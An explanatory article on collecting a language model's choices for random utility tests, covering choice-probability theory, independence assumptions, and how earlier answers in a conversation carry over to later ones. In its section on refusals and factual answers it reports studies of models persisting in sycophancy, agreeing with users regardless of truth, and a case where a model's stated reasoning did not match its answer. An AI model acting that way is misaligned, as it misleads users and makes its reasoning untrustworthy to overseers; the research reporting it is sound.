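# Sampling a language model's choices for random utility tests: fresh contexts, single conversations and decoding settings

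## What a random utility test assumes about its data

A random utility test is a statistical test of whether an agent's varying choices could come from a stable distribution of preferences. Economists and psychologists developed such tests for people, who often choose differently when offered the same options twice. Researchers now run them on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually pick each token partly at random. One reason is that firms and academics use these models to stand in for customers in market research and to shop on a user's behalf. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) point out in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* that such uses often assume the model has a strict order of preference over the options.

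The mathematics of random utility tests applies to any agent that chooses, but the statistics also depend on how the experimenter collected the choices. Collecting choices from a language model differs from collecting them from a person in a laboratory.

### Why one inconsistent answer proves nothing

Suppose a model chooses between laptops two at a time and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it always answered the same question the same way, this cycle alone would show that its preferences are intransitive, meaning that no assignment of values to the laptops can account for them. But a language model may well answer differently on the next run, and random answers can also form a cycle. If an agent has no preference among the laptops and tosses a fair coin for each pair, its three answers can form eight equally likely patterns. Two of these are cycles, so the agent will appear to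 have intransitive preferences a quarter of the time.

A test therefore works with choice probabilities. A menu is the set of options on offer in one choice, and a choice probability is the probability that the model picks a given option from a given menu under stated sampling conditions. The usual way to estimate it is to put the same menu to the model many times and count how often it picks the option. For example, 130 choices of A in 200 trials give an estimate of 0.65. Some models allow the probabilities to be read directly instead. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the model's distribution over the first token of its reply. This avoids repeated trials but requires treating that token as the model's choice.

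### Two meanings of "random utility"

In a random utility model, or RUM, each choice follows a ranking that the agent draws from one fixed probability distribution over rankings. The agent takes whichever option on the menu stands highest in the ranking it has drawn. So the probability of choosing option x from menu M is

P(x from M) = total weight of the rankings in which x stands above everything else in M.

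*Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) describes the distribution over rankings as "arbitrary but fixed". An agent may, for example, put half its weight on one ranking and half on the exact reverse, but the same weights must apply to every menu. If the weights could differ between menus, the model could reproduce any choice probabilities, so no data could contradict it.

Economists often picture the distribution as a population of people, each with one ranking. It can equally describe a single individual whose preferences vary from occasion to occasion, and a test on one language model needs this second reading. The word "utility" comes from an equivalent formulation. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak proved in 1960 that choice probabilities for pairs come from a distribution over rankings exactly when they come from randomly varying utilities, one per option, that never tie. The utilities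 may depend on one another in any way. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) sets out the theorem. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, prefer the term "mixture model of transitive preference" for the same model.

The independent-noise model is much narrower. Each option has a fixed score, the agent adds fresh independent noise to every score at each choice, and the option with the highest total wins. The noise has the same distribution for every option. In Louis Thurstone's version it follows the normal curve. The Bradley-Terry model uses a different curve, which leads to a simple formula for pairs:

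P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are the two scores. Duncan Luce's choice model extends the formula to larger menus, with one term in the denominator for each option. All these versions have one true order of the options, and every departure from it is noise. A general RUM can contain several orders, none of them more genuine than the rest.

Luce's formula has the same form as the last step of a language model's computation, which turns token scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) builds on this similarity and treats token scores as utilities. The similarity alone does not make a language model an independent-noise chooser, because the network computes its scores from the whole prompt. A may receive a different score next to B than next to C, so testing whether the scores are stable requires data from several menus.

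Researchers use "random utility" for both the wide and the narrow class. Regenwetter and colleagues observe that econometricians usually mean fixed utilities plus noise, and find the label a bit odd because the utilities themselves are not random. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) also uses "random utility" for a fixed utility plus an error, and has a separate name for models in which the utility function itself varies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use the narrow definition too. They reject that class for most of the language models and tasks they examined, and propose a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models instead. But this mixture is still a RUM in the wide sense, because each Bradley-Terry component is a RUM and a weighted average of RUMs is also a RUM.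 A claim that a language model "violates random utility" can therefore mean either that no single noisy order fits its choices or that no stable distribution over orders fits them.

### Four conditions on choice probabilities

Nobody can observe the distribution over rankings, so a test checks conditions that the choice probabilities must meet if such a distribution exists.

| Condition | Requirement | True of every RUM? | True of the independent-noise model? |
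|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) is at most 2, for every three options in either direction round the cycle | Yes | Yes |
| Regularity | Adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of an option already there | Yes | Yes |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time | No | Yes |
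| Strong stochastic transitivity | Under the same premises, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities | No | Yes |

The triangle inequality holds because a ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A"; all three together would form a cycle. The sum of the three probabilities is the average number of these statements that a randomly drawn ranking satisfies, so it cannot exceed 2.

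Regularity holds in a RUM because every ranking that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B. Adding C to a menu of A and B therefore cannot make A more likely to be chosen. If A is chosen over B 60 per cent of the time, its share cannot rise to 65 per cent when C is added.

Strong stochastic transitivity depends on the fixed scores. In the independent-noise model, P(A over B) depends only on the gap between the two scores and never falls as the gap widens. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. A must therefore be chosen over C at least as often as A is chosen over B or B over C. A mixture of rankings has no common scale of scores, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

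How much of the RUM do these conditions capture? If the experiment uses only pairs and no more than five options, the triangle inequalities capture all of it: probabilities that satisfy every one of them come from some distribution over rankings. Beyond five options further inequalities appear, and they multiply fast. Regenwetter and colleagues report a total of 910 for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. When the experiment includes larger menus, regularity is necessary but not sufficient. If it includes every possible menu, the Block-Marschak inequalities give a complete description. Each of them states that some group of rankings cannot have negative weight. For three options, one of them is

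1 − P(A over B) − P(A over C) + P(A from {A, B, C}) ≥ 0,

where the left-hand side is the weight of the rankings in which A comes last.

### Three rankings that make a majority cycle

The difference between the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity is easiest to see in an example. Take an agent that gives equal weight to three rankings, written best first: ABC, BCA and CAB. A stands above B in ABC and CAB. B stands above C in ABC and BCA, and C stands above A in BCA and CAB. Hence

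P(A over B) = P(B over C) = P(C over A) = 2/3.

The sum is exactly 2, so the RUM condition holds, as it must for an agent built out of rankings. But weak stochastic transitivity fails, because A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but A beats C only a third of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which voters with transitive preferences produce a cyclic majority, with the successive states of one agent in place of the voters. If the agent draws a new ranking for every pair, its three answers will form a cycle in one run out of three (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other), which is more often than the coin-tosser's answers do.

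Regenwetter and colleagues conclude from this example that a failure of weak stochastic transitivity is not evidence of intransitive preferences, and they recommend abandoning that condition as a model of transitive individuals. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) concludes from the same fact that not every RUM should count as the behaviour of a rational individual. The two positions are compatible, because an agent can draw from a stable distribution over transitive rankings and still have no overall order that someone could rely on when delegating a decision to it.

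Weak stochastic transitivity does not guarantee a RUM either. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time, and A beats C 60 per cent of the time. The majority choices give the order ABC. But C beats A 40 per cent of the time, so the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A sum to 2.2, which no distribution over rankings can produce. Results from Wasson and colleagues suggest that such cases are not rare in practice. Of the 60 choice sets they took from five language models, 36 met the weak condition and only 13 met the RUM condition.

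### From frequencies to a verdict

A test begins with a fixed set of options and menus. The experimenter collects repeated choices from each menu and computes their frequencies. The probabilities that a RUM allows form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, inside the space of all possible choice probabilities. For three options and pairwise menus, this space is a cube, and the RUM region is the cube with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves about two-thirds of the volume. The region shrinks to 25 per cent of the space with four options and 5 per cent with five, so a test with more options is stricter.

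The test then measures the distance from the observed frequencies to the nearest point of the polytope, for example as the sum of squared differences. If the frequencies lie inside the polytope, the distance is zero and the RUM fits perfectly.

A positive distance does not by itself show a violation. The agent with three rankings sits exactly on the boundary of the polytope, so with 100 independent choices per pair, its estimated sum will be above 2 nearly half the time. The standard error of the sum is about 0.08, so a value of 2.08 is unremarkable. With 2,000 choices per pair, the number of queries Chang and colleagues made for each menu, the standard error drops to about 0.02, and 2.08 would be hard to explain by chance. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016), which applies a test of this kind to British household spending, similarly reports many distances that are positive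 but statistically insignificant.

The last step is to compare the observed distance with what sampling error alone could produce. Chang and colleagues use a bootstrap, generating thousands of artificial data sets from the observed one to see how far the distance moves. Regenwetter and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test with a specially derived reference distribution, because the best-fitting point lies on a face of the polytope, where the textbook chi-squared distribution doesn't apply. Song and colleagues compute a Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's support for the restricted model to their support for an unrestricted one. The choice of method can change the result. Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is a famous demonstration of intransitive choice in people, but when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed it in 1985 with an appropriate reference distribution, only one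 of the violations remained significant.

Counting cycles cannot replace this step. In the human data that Regenwetter and colleagues analysed, two data sets with two majority cycles each violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly, while three others with four majority cycles each fitted it acceptably. In a forced choice, the agent must name one option and cannot express indifference, so the test applies to rankings without ties. Data that fail the test may still be compatible with a looser kind of transitive preference.

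### Where independence enters

The standard calculation of sampling error, which is how much the frequencies vary by chance, assumes that the choices are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that no draw affects another and all come from the same distribution. If the choices are identically distributed, each frequency estimates a single probability p rather than an average of several. The usual formula for the standard error of a frequency, √(p(1 − p)/n), is correct only if the n draws are independent.

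A random utility model (RUM) does not itself require repeated answers to be independent. Suppose an agent draws a ranking, keeps it for ten questions, and then draws another. Its choice probabilities satisfy every RUM condition, but if the experimenter asks the same question ten times while the agent keeps one ranking, the ten answers give no more information than one.

The independence assumption also keeps the statistics manageable. Five options make ten pairs, and presenting each pair 20 times gives 200 answers, with 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations. If the experimenter assumes only that each complete round of ten comparisons is an independent draw, describing the agent fully takes 1,023 free parameters. If every single comparison is independent, it takes only ten, one probability per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues considered it an open question whether a weaker assumption would work without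 requiring many more parameters.

In experiments with people, choices are at best approximately independent, because people remember what they chose. Experimenters try to limit this effect by putting unrelated decoy questions between the comparisons and forbidding participants to go back to earlier answers. With a language model, they can avoid it by using fresh-context draws, where the model makes each choice in a new request that contains no earlier choice. Song and colleagues ran each trial separately for this reason. In a conversation-conditioned draw, the model's earlier choices are still in its context, the text it processes before it answers.

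The two kinds of draw differ because language models are autoregressive: they generate each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be successive choices from the same menu M. Their joint probability is

in fresh contexts: p(c₁ | M) × p(c₂ | M) × … × p(cₙ | M)

in one conversation: p(c₁ | M) × p(c₂ | M, c₁) × … × p(cₙ | M, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". In fresh contexts every factor is the same function, provided that the model, the prompt and the settings stay the same, and this is the i.i.d. assumption written out. In a conversation each factor is conditioned on the earlier answers, and from the second factor on it need not equal the choice probability that the experimenter set out to estimate. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) draws the same distinction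 for mathematical problem-solving, and adds an intermediate design in which only the latest attempt stays in the context.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes that the chain rule of probability factors every joint distribution in the form of the second line, so the second line does not prove that the answers are dependent. If earlier answers had no effect on later ones, it would reduce to the first line. Experiments are needed to find out whether they have an effect and how large it is.

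Choices can also depend on each other within a single reply, as in list draws, where the model writes several choices one after another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that requesting 20 draws at once produced what amounted to one constructed sequence instead of 20 independent samples.

Even independent draws depend on the experimenter's sampling settings. The most important is the temperature, the number by which the software divides the model's token scores before sampling. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. In some cases, this effect is large enough to move an agent like the one with three rankings across the limit of 2.

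## What earlier answers in a conversation do to later ones

Carryover is the effect of earlier questions and answers in a conversation on a later choice. The clearest measurements of it come from requests for random numbers and questions with correct answers, so applying them to preferences requires some care.

### Four forms of carryover

Suppose a model chooses between laptops A and B ten times in one conversation, and that in fresh contexts it would choose each half the time. If it tends to repeat its last answer, its choices come in runs, such as AAABBBBBAA. If it tends to move away from its last answer, they alternate more often than they would by chance, as in ABABBABABA. The model chooses A five times in each sequence, so choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish the two tendencies.

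The usual measure of such dependence is the autocorrelation, the correlation between choices a fixed number of steps apart. That number of steps is the lag. With two options and a lag of one, the autocorrelation has a simple form if the probabilities stay steady over the conversation:

autocorrelation = P(A, given that the last choice was A) − P(A, given that the last choice was B).

The autocorrelation between consecutive choices is zero if the previous choice makes no difference, positive if the model tends to repeat its previous choice and negative if it tends to switch. A model that picks A 80 per cent of the time after an A and 20 per cent of the time after a B has an autocorrelation of 0.6, although it still picks A half the time overall.

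Carryover can also occur across different menus. A model that has chosen A over B and B over C may then choose A over C because the earlier answers imply it. Its answers within one conversation would then follow a single ranking, even if its answers in fresh contexts vary between several rankings. The autocorrelation for one menu would not detect this, because the model isn't repeating an earlier choice. This kind of carryover would instead appear as answers that fit one ranking within each conversation, with the ranking differing between conversations.

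The model may also copy features of an earlier reply besides the option it named, such as its wording, its length or the position of the chosen option. If the model keeps choosing the first laptop listed, its choices will vary when the experimenter shuffles the order. Copying a position looks the same as repeating a choice if the order never changes.

Evidence of carryover has to come from a comparison with fresh contexts or from a later choice that depends on an earlier one. A run of identical answers is not enough, because a model with a strong preference for A will also answer A ten times in a row in fresh contexts.

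### Separate completions and sequences in early models

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, compared separate completions of a fixed prompt (fresh-context draws) with sequences of completions (list draws). They tested four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions. The models had to produce two-digit decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one task, and short sentences from a toy grammar in which every word had a fixed probability in the other. Each prompt contained zero to ten examples. For separate completions, they computed the model's probability for every possible answer, and for sequences they had the model write ten runs of ten answers.

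The separate completions generally came closer to the target distribution. In the sequences, the models tended to keep copying the form of their earlier sentences, and a single accidental phrase could start the copying. Given one example sentence, Alpaca-7B wrote nine of its ten sentences in the form noun, verb, noun ("cat ate book"). Given ten examples, it ended its fifth sentence with "the cat and the mouse", which the grammar does not allow, and ended the next three with the same words.

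The comparison cannot isolate the effect of context, because the decoding settings differed too. The probabilities for separate completions assumed a temperature of 1 and no truncation. The sequences used a temperature of 0.8, top-p truncation at 0.95 (sampling only from the most probable tokens that together reach 95 per cent probability) and a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. The penalty should have discouraged copying, which makes the repeated phrase more striking. Renda and colleagues say that sequences might do better with other settings.

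### Four ways to ask for a random digit

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller comparison with newer models. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate digits from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and varied how much of its earlier output the model could see.

| Sampling mode | What the model sees | Frequencies of the digits | Dependence between digits |
|---|---|---|---|
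| Independent | Only the request | Strongly uneven | Little or none |
| All history | The request and every earlier digit | Close to even | Small negative autocorrelations at lags from one to ten |
| Last answer only | The request and the latest digit | Strongly uneven | Strong autocorrelation that changes sign at each lag |
| Batched | One request for 1,024 digits, and the digits written so far | Close to even in some cases | In some lists, a pattern that repeats every ten digits |

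In the two history modes, the earlier digits were listed in a sentence of a new prompt, not shown as earlier turns of a chat. The experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing past answers but doesn't reproduce an ordinary conversation.

The all-history mode gave the best frequencies, and the model achieved them by avoiding its recent answers. Gu and colleagues print a history of 60 digits that shows this. The first ten include every digit exactly once, and so do the next ten, whereas ten independent draws would all differ only about once in 2,800 attempts. No digit follows itself, though independent draws would produce about six such repeats. The frequencies are also more even than independent draws would usually produce. Each digit appears five, six or seven times, whereas in 60 independent draws some digits would usually appear only two or three times and others nine or ten.

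When the context held only the model's last answer, the model moved away from that answer but could not balance the rest. It tended to alternate between low digits (1 and 2) and a high one (7), which explains why the autocorrelation changed sign at each lag. Removing most of the history therefore made the dependence stronger, so an experimenter who shortens the context to reduce carryover could increase it.

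The model's stated reasoning did not reliably predict its answers. One summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described the earlier digits as irrelevant, planned an independent draw and settled on 1, but the model then answered 4. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to avoid its latest digit even when its reasoning stated that it should ignore the history. An instruction to ignore earlier answers, or a model's agreement to do so, is therefore not evidence that its answers are independent.

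The benefit of a full history also depends on the model. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, produced uneven frequencies even when it could see every earlier digit.

Changing the decoding settings did not fix the uneven frequencies of independent draws in Gu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and the limit on the number of candidate tokens, one setting at a time. For uniform targets, the p-value of the fit stayed close to zero at every setting. For a normal distribution, the highest p-value was about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Higher temperatures brought the frequencies somewhat closer to the target, but even at a temperature of 10 they failed the test, and many answers no longer had a usable format. These trials covered only independent draws, so they don't show whether a higher temperature would weaken the tendency to avoid recent answers.

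Fresh contexts remove carryover from earlier answers but not position effects, which arise without any history. Gu and colleagues asked for one of five game actions and found that Qwen and Gemini models favoured particular positions in the list. The favourite was "up" when the order was left, right, up, down, fire, but "left" and "right" when the order was up, down, left, right, fire.

The second result is that Qwen3-8B put about two-thirds of its probability on a single digit when it had to name one immediately, while its base model gave no digit more than 14 per cent. The base model had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This difference may help explain why Renda and colleagues found separate completions better while Gu and colleagues found a full history better. Most of the older models were base models, and they often had examples in the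 prompt. Renda and colleagues also found that instruction training made the distributions worse.

### Lists against separate requests

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) extended the comparison to 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. They asked each model for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 probability distributions, once as a single list and once through 1,000 separate requests. They sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. A set of numbers passed if a statistical test at the 1 per cent level did not reject the requested distribution.

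The lists passed the test for between zero and six of the 15 distributions, with a median of one. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed for none, and the other passed for one.

In one task, which resembles a choice between two options, the model had to answer 0 or 1, with 1 coming up 70 per cent of the time. With separate requests, six models missed the target share by 31 or 32 percentage points, about as far as if they had always answered 1. In the lists, no model missed by more than 16 points. A model that almost always gives the likelier answer when each request asks for one answer can therefore produce a plausible mixture when it writes many answers in a row.

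Zhao and colleagues attribute the lists' better results to the model's ability to compensate for what it has already written. But in the two models they tested at different list lengths, the numbers drifted further from the target once the lists grew beyond about 1,000. The prompts also differed in more than the number of answers, because the list prompt told the model to act as a random number generator and produce independent samples.

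These pass rates compare frequencies and don't directly measure dependence. A list can even pass because its numbers depend on each other. For example, the 60 digits from Gemini would fit an even distribution better than most independent samples do.

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) checked both properties on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*. They collected 256 numbers in each of 25 runs. Separate requests gave biased frequencies and lists gave high autocorrelation, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' results.

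Choi and colleagues also tried a method between separate requests and lists. It keeps a set of 16 numbers and repeatedly replaces some of them, each time showing the model the remaining numbers in a random order. With the base model, this gave better frequencies than separate requests and less autocorrelation than lists. The shuffling probably helps, because it hides which number came last and so leaves no sequence to continue. But they also discarded most of the intermediate sets, which by itself lowers the autocorrelation. A more basic drawback for random utility tests is that the method samples from a compromise between many conditional distributions, which need not match the model's choice probabilities in a fresh context.

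### What random-number tasks can tell us about preferences

These experiments measure how closely each method's output matches a distribution that the researcher has specified. A random utility test has no such target, because its purpose is to find out the model's own choice probabilities. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the experiments that separate requests are a bad way to sample a language model for such a test.

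Suppose we ask a model, in separate requests, to answer 1 with a probability of 70 per cent, and it answers 1 every time. It fails the task, but the requests correctly show that its probability of choosing 1 is close to 100 per cent. If the same model writes a list of answers in which 70 per cent are 1s, it follows the instruction better, but the list tells us less about any single fresh choice. The two figures describe the model under different conditions, so neither can replace the other.

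The tendency to move away from recent answers may not transfer from digits to preferences either. When the task is to spread digits evenly, the model has a reason to pick one it hasn't used for a while. A model that has just recommended laptop A has no similar reason to recommend B next, and it may have a reason to stand by its answer.

The finding that earlier answers affect later ones even when they should not does transfer. The prompts specified a fixed distribution, and the list prompts explicitly called for independent samples. If carryover appears under those instructions, an experimenter can hardly assume that it disappears without an instruction to answer independently.

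### Repetition in refusals and factual answers

Conversations about facts and requests are closer to ordinary use. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) examined whether refusing requests, giving false answers and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) persist from one reply to the next. They built 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns for each combination of model and data set, and used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

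They summarised persistence by adding the probability that the behaviour continues once it has appeared to the probability that it stays absent when the previous reply lacked it. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. For two states, the amount above 1 is the autocorrelation at lag one. The sum averaged 1.31 over three open models and six data sets.

Refusals persisted most, with sums of 1.57 and 1.59. On one set of requests, the models refused 90 per cent of the time after a refusal and about 33 per cent of the time otherwise. False answers persisted much less, with sums of 1.12 and 1.13. The sums for sycophancy were 1.14 and 1.33. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns.

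These figures probably overstate carryover. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to imitate a coherent conversation. The model might therefore refuse two neighbouring requests even if each were asked in a fresh context, and this alone would push the sum above 1. Persistence fell when the researchers shuffled the questions. They take this as a sign that carryover requires a coherent conversation, but persistence would also have fallen if the similarity of neighbouring questions had caused part of it. Asking each question in a fresh context, in the same order, would separate the two explanations.

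*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) made a more direct comparison. The user revealed a mathematical problem piece by piece, and the model had to reply to each message by either answering or saying that it needed more information. The user's messages were the same in both conditions, but the model's own replies stayed in the context in only one. The table gives the share of 48 problems that each model solved after the last message.

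| Model | Own replies kept | Own replies dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The differences were statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B but not for Llama-4 Scout. When its own earlier replies were in the context, Mistral-7B tended to repeat its requests for more information even after the last message had supplied everything. Without those replies, it gave an answer.

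Şenol notes that dropping the replies also shortens the context and changes the position of every remaining message. The result therefore measures the net effect of keeping the replies, and their content may account for only part of that effect.

A second experiment tracked stock levels, budgets and similar records over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to 10 per cent within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. In GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on this point, repeated answers from the same context still agreed with each other much more than with the truth. If an experimenter samples many preference choices after one shared history, the choices may likewise agree because of that history.

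### When the model does not repeat itself

Repetition is only part of what happens in such conversations. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on one false answer for up to four turns. Once the model accepted it, the researchers saved the conversation, edited copies of it in various ways, and asked the question again in each version. The final question was always worded the same and told the model to disregard prior claims. The temperature was zero, so random sampling could not explain differences between versions.

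In a test on 46 saved conversations, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 correctly with the full history and 42 with a neutral history, which contained only the original question and a bland acknowledgement. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the large effect may be limited to one small model.

In another edit, the researchers removed all the user's pressure but left the original question and the model's own correct answer in place. Llama then answered only 23 of 46 correctly, against 42 with an empty history, even though it could have done very well by repeating its earlier answer. One possible reason is that Llama had been told to disregard prior claims and treated its own answer as one of them. Another is that a repeated question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Either effect could arise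 when an experimenter presents the same menu repeatedly in one conversation.

When the models failed to recover, they did not always stick to the false answer. In an earlier set of 126 saved conversations from five models, 68 answers with the full history were correct and 20 clearly endorsed the falsehood. In 36 cases, the model hedged or declined to answer. Carryover can thus move probability to a response that is not on the menu, which a count of repeated choices would miss. Dutta and colleagues also point out that a fresh context removes several things at once, including the user's pressure, the model's own commitment and the recency of the false answer.

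Earlier answers can also make later ones more accurate. In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B marked claims as true or false, with its earlier marks kept in the context. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, it got 65 per cent right when it marked four claims in one context and 71 per cent right when it marked 64 claims. The final mark was the majority of 25 passes in both cases, so voting does not explain the gain. The model seems to have used its earlier marks as information. Even helpful carryover is a problem for a test of preferences, because it makes later answers fit earlier ones more closely than separate answers would.

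### Copied style in real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer users' messages from real chats with either the full history or one of several reduced histories. GPT-5 then judged which reply was better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave results as good as the full history, or better. It also made the new replies about a quarter shorter, because the models repeated less earlier material.

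In one chat, a user first asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. With its earlier reply in context, the model carried over a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the chat records, so another system had often written them. In a further test, Huang and colleagues showed each model its own replies, and histories without those replies often did about as well as full ones. Models evidently respond to replies in the context whether or not they wrote them. As a control, when the researchers removed the earlier replies altogether, they put a short placeholder where each had been. This kept the number and order of messages the same, although the length of the context still changed.

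### How much of this applies to preferences

Whether a model repeats or departs from its earlier answers appears to depend on what the task rewards. When it must produce digits evenly, it avoids those it used recently. When it handles a series of similar requests, it tends to keep refusing or asking for information once it has done so, and when it judges related claims, it uses its earlier judgements. Models also copy the form of earlier text, both in toy sentences and in real conversations. None of these cases is a close analogue for preference questions, which have no target distribution and no correct answer.

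It still seems more likely that a model will repeat its earlier answers or stay consistent with them. A stated preference for A is a reason to choose A again, and a coherent series of questions about laptops resembles the conversations in which refusals persisted. But Llama failed to repeat its own correct answers, which is evidence against a general rule. The size of the effect is even less certain because it varied widely between models on the same task.

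The evidence on preferences is thin where a random utility test needs it. None of these experiments presents the same menu, with no right answer and no prescribed frequencies, both in fresh contexts and in a conversation. None has a model choose between A and B, then B and C, then A and C to test whether the earlier choices make the last one more consistent, or shuffles the positions of preferred options within a conversation to distinguish repeating a choice from copying its position. Until such data exist for a given model and set of options, an experimenter who samples choices within a conversation does not know in which direction carryover has moved the choice probabilities.

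## How dependent choices create and hide violations

Dependence between choices can distort either the observed frequencies or the estimate of their sampling error, and the two problems have different remedies.

When dependence between answers only makes the standard error wrong, the frequencies are still centred on the fresh-context choice probabilities, but they vary more or less than the i.i.d. formula predicts. The experimenter can fix this by collecting more conversations and by clustering, which means treating each conversation, not each answer, as the independent unit. Carryover that shifts the probabilities is more serious, because collecting more conversations then only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probabilities.

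### A unanimous cycle from an indifferent model

In a constructed example, a model has no preference among laptops A, B and C. The experimenter presents each of the three pairs 20 times in one long conversation. The model picks at random the first time it sees a pair, then repeats that answer the other 19 times. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that a person who faces one choice 20 times in a row might also give 20 identical answers.

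Like the coin-tosser's answers, the first answers to the three pairs form a cycle a quarter of the time. Repeating them makes the cycle unanimous, for example A over B, B over C and C over A in 20 answers out of 20. The three frequencies then sum to 3, the maximum, and a test that assumes i.i.d. answers decisively rejects the RUM. Even the RUM most favourable to this cycle gives each of the three answers a probability of only 2/3, so 60 independent answers would all agree with the cycle with probability (2/3)⁶⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion. Asking each pair 200 times would make the rejections look even stronger, and they would happen just as often.

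The other three-quarters of the runs are also misleading, because each shows a unanimous ranking such as BCA, and an experimenter would conclude that the model has a firm order of preference.

Only the standard errors are wrong here, because each pair splits evenly over many conversations. With 50 conversations, the sum of the three frequencies would centre on 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.12, and would almost never reach 2. With a single conversation, a clustered analysis has only one unit and correctly yields no standard error, since the run contains just one independent answer per pair.

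### What a dependent draw is worth

Carryover will usually be weaker than perfect repetition. Let r be the lag-one autocorrelation, which was 0.6 for the model that picks A 80 per cent of the time after an A and 20 per cent after a B. If each answer depends only on the one before it, the answers form a two-state Markov chain, and the correlation is r² between answers two steps apart, r³ at three steps, and so on.

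The variance of an observed frequency depends on all these correlations. For n independent draws it is p(1 − p)/n. For a long chain that is stationary, meaning that the probability of A is the same at every step, it becomes

variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + r)/(1 − r).

*Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach* (2015) derives an equivalent formula from the chain's switching probabilities. At r = 0.6 the last factor is 4, so 100 answers estimate the frequency only as well as 25 independent ones, which makes the effective sample size 25. The page *effective sample size* in the manual for Stan, a statistical program, explains that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, not of the raw count.

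The next table applies the formula to a two-sided test of whether a model picks A exactly half the time. The test has a nominal error rate of 5 per cent and wrongly treats the answers as independent.

| Correlation r | Variance factor | What 100 answers are worth | Actual false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.25 | 400 | about 0.01% |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 54 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 25 | 33% |
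| 0.9 | 19 | 5 | 65% |

With 100 answers, the tester expects a standard error of 0.05 and rejects if the frequency is more than 1.96 standard errors from one-half. The true standard error is 0.10, so the cut-off is only 0.98 true standard errors from one-half, and the frequency falls beyond it by chance about 33 per cent of the time.

A test of one triangle inequality is one-sided, which lowers the false rejection rate somewhat. For the agent with three equally weighted rankings, the probabilities sum to exactly 2. If its answers to each pair formed a chain with r = 0.6, a nominal 5 per cent test would wrongly reject about 21 per cent of the time.

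The formula is a long-run approximation. Dekking and Kong (2011) give the exact variance for any number of draws in *Multimodality of the Markov binomial distribution*. For a stationary chain with r = 0.6, their factor is 3.93 for 100 draws and 3.63 for 20, so the approximation introduces little error.

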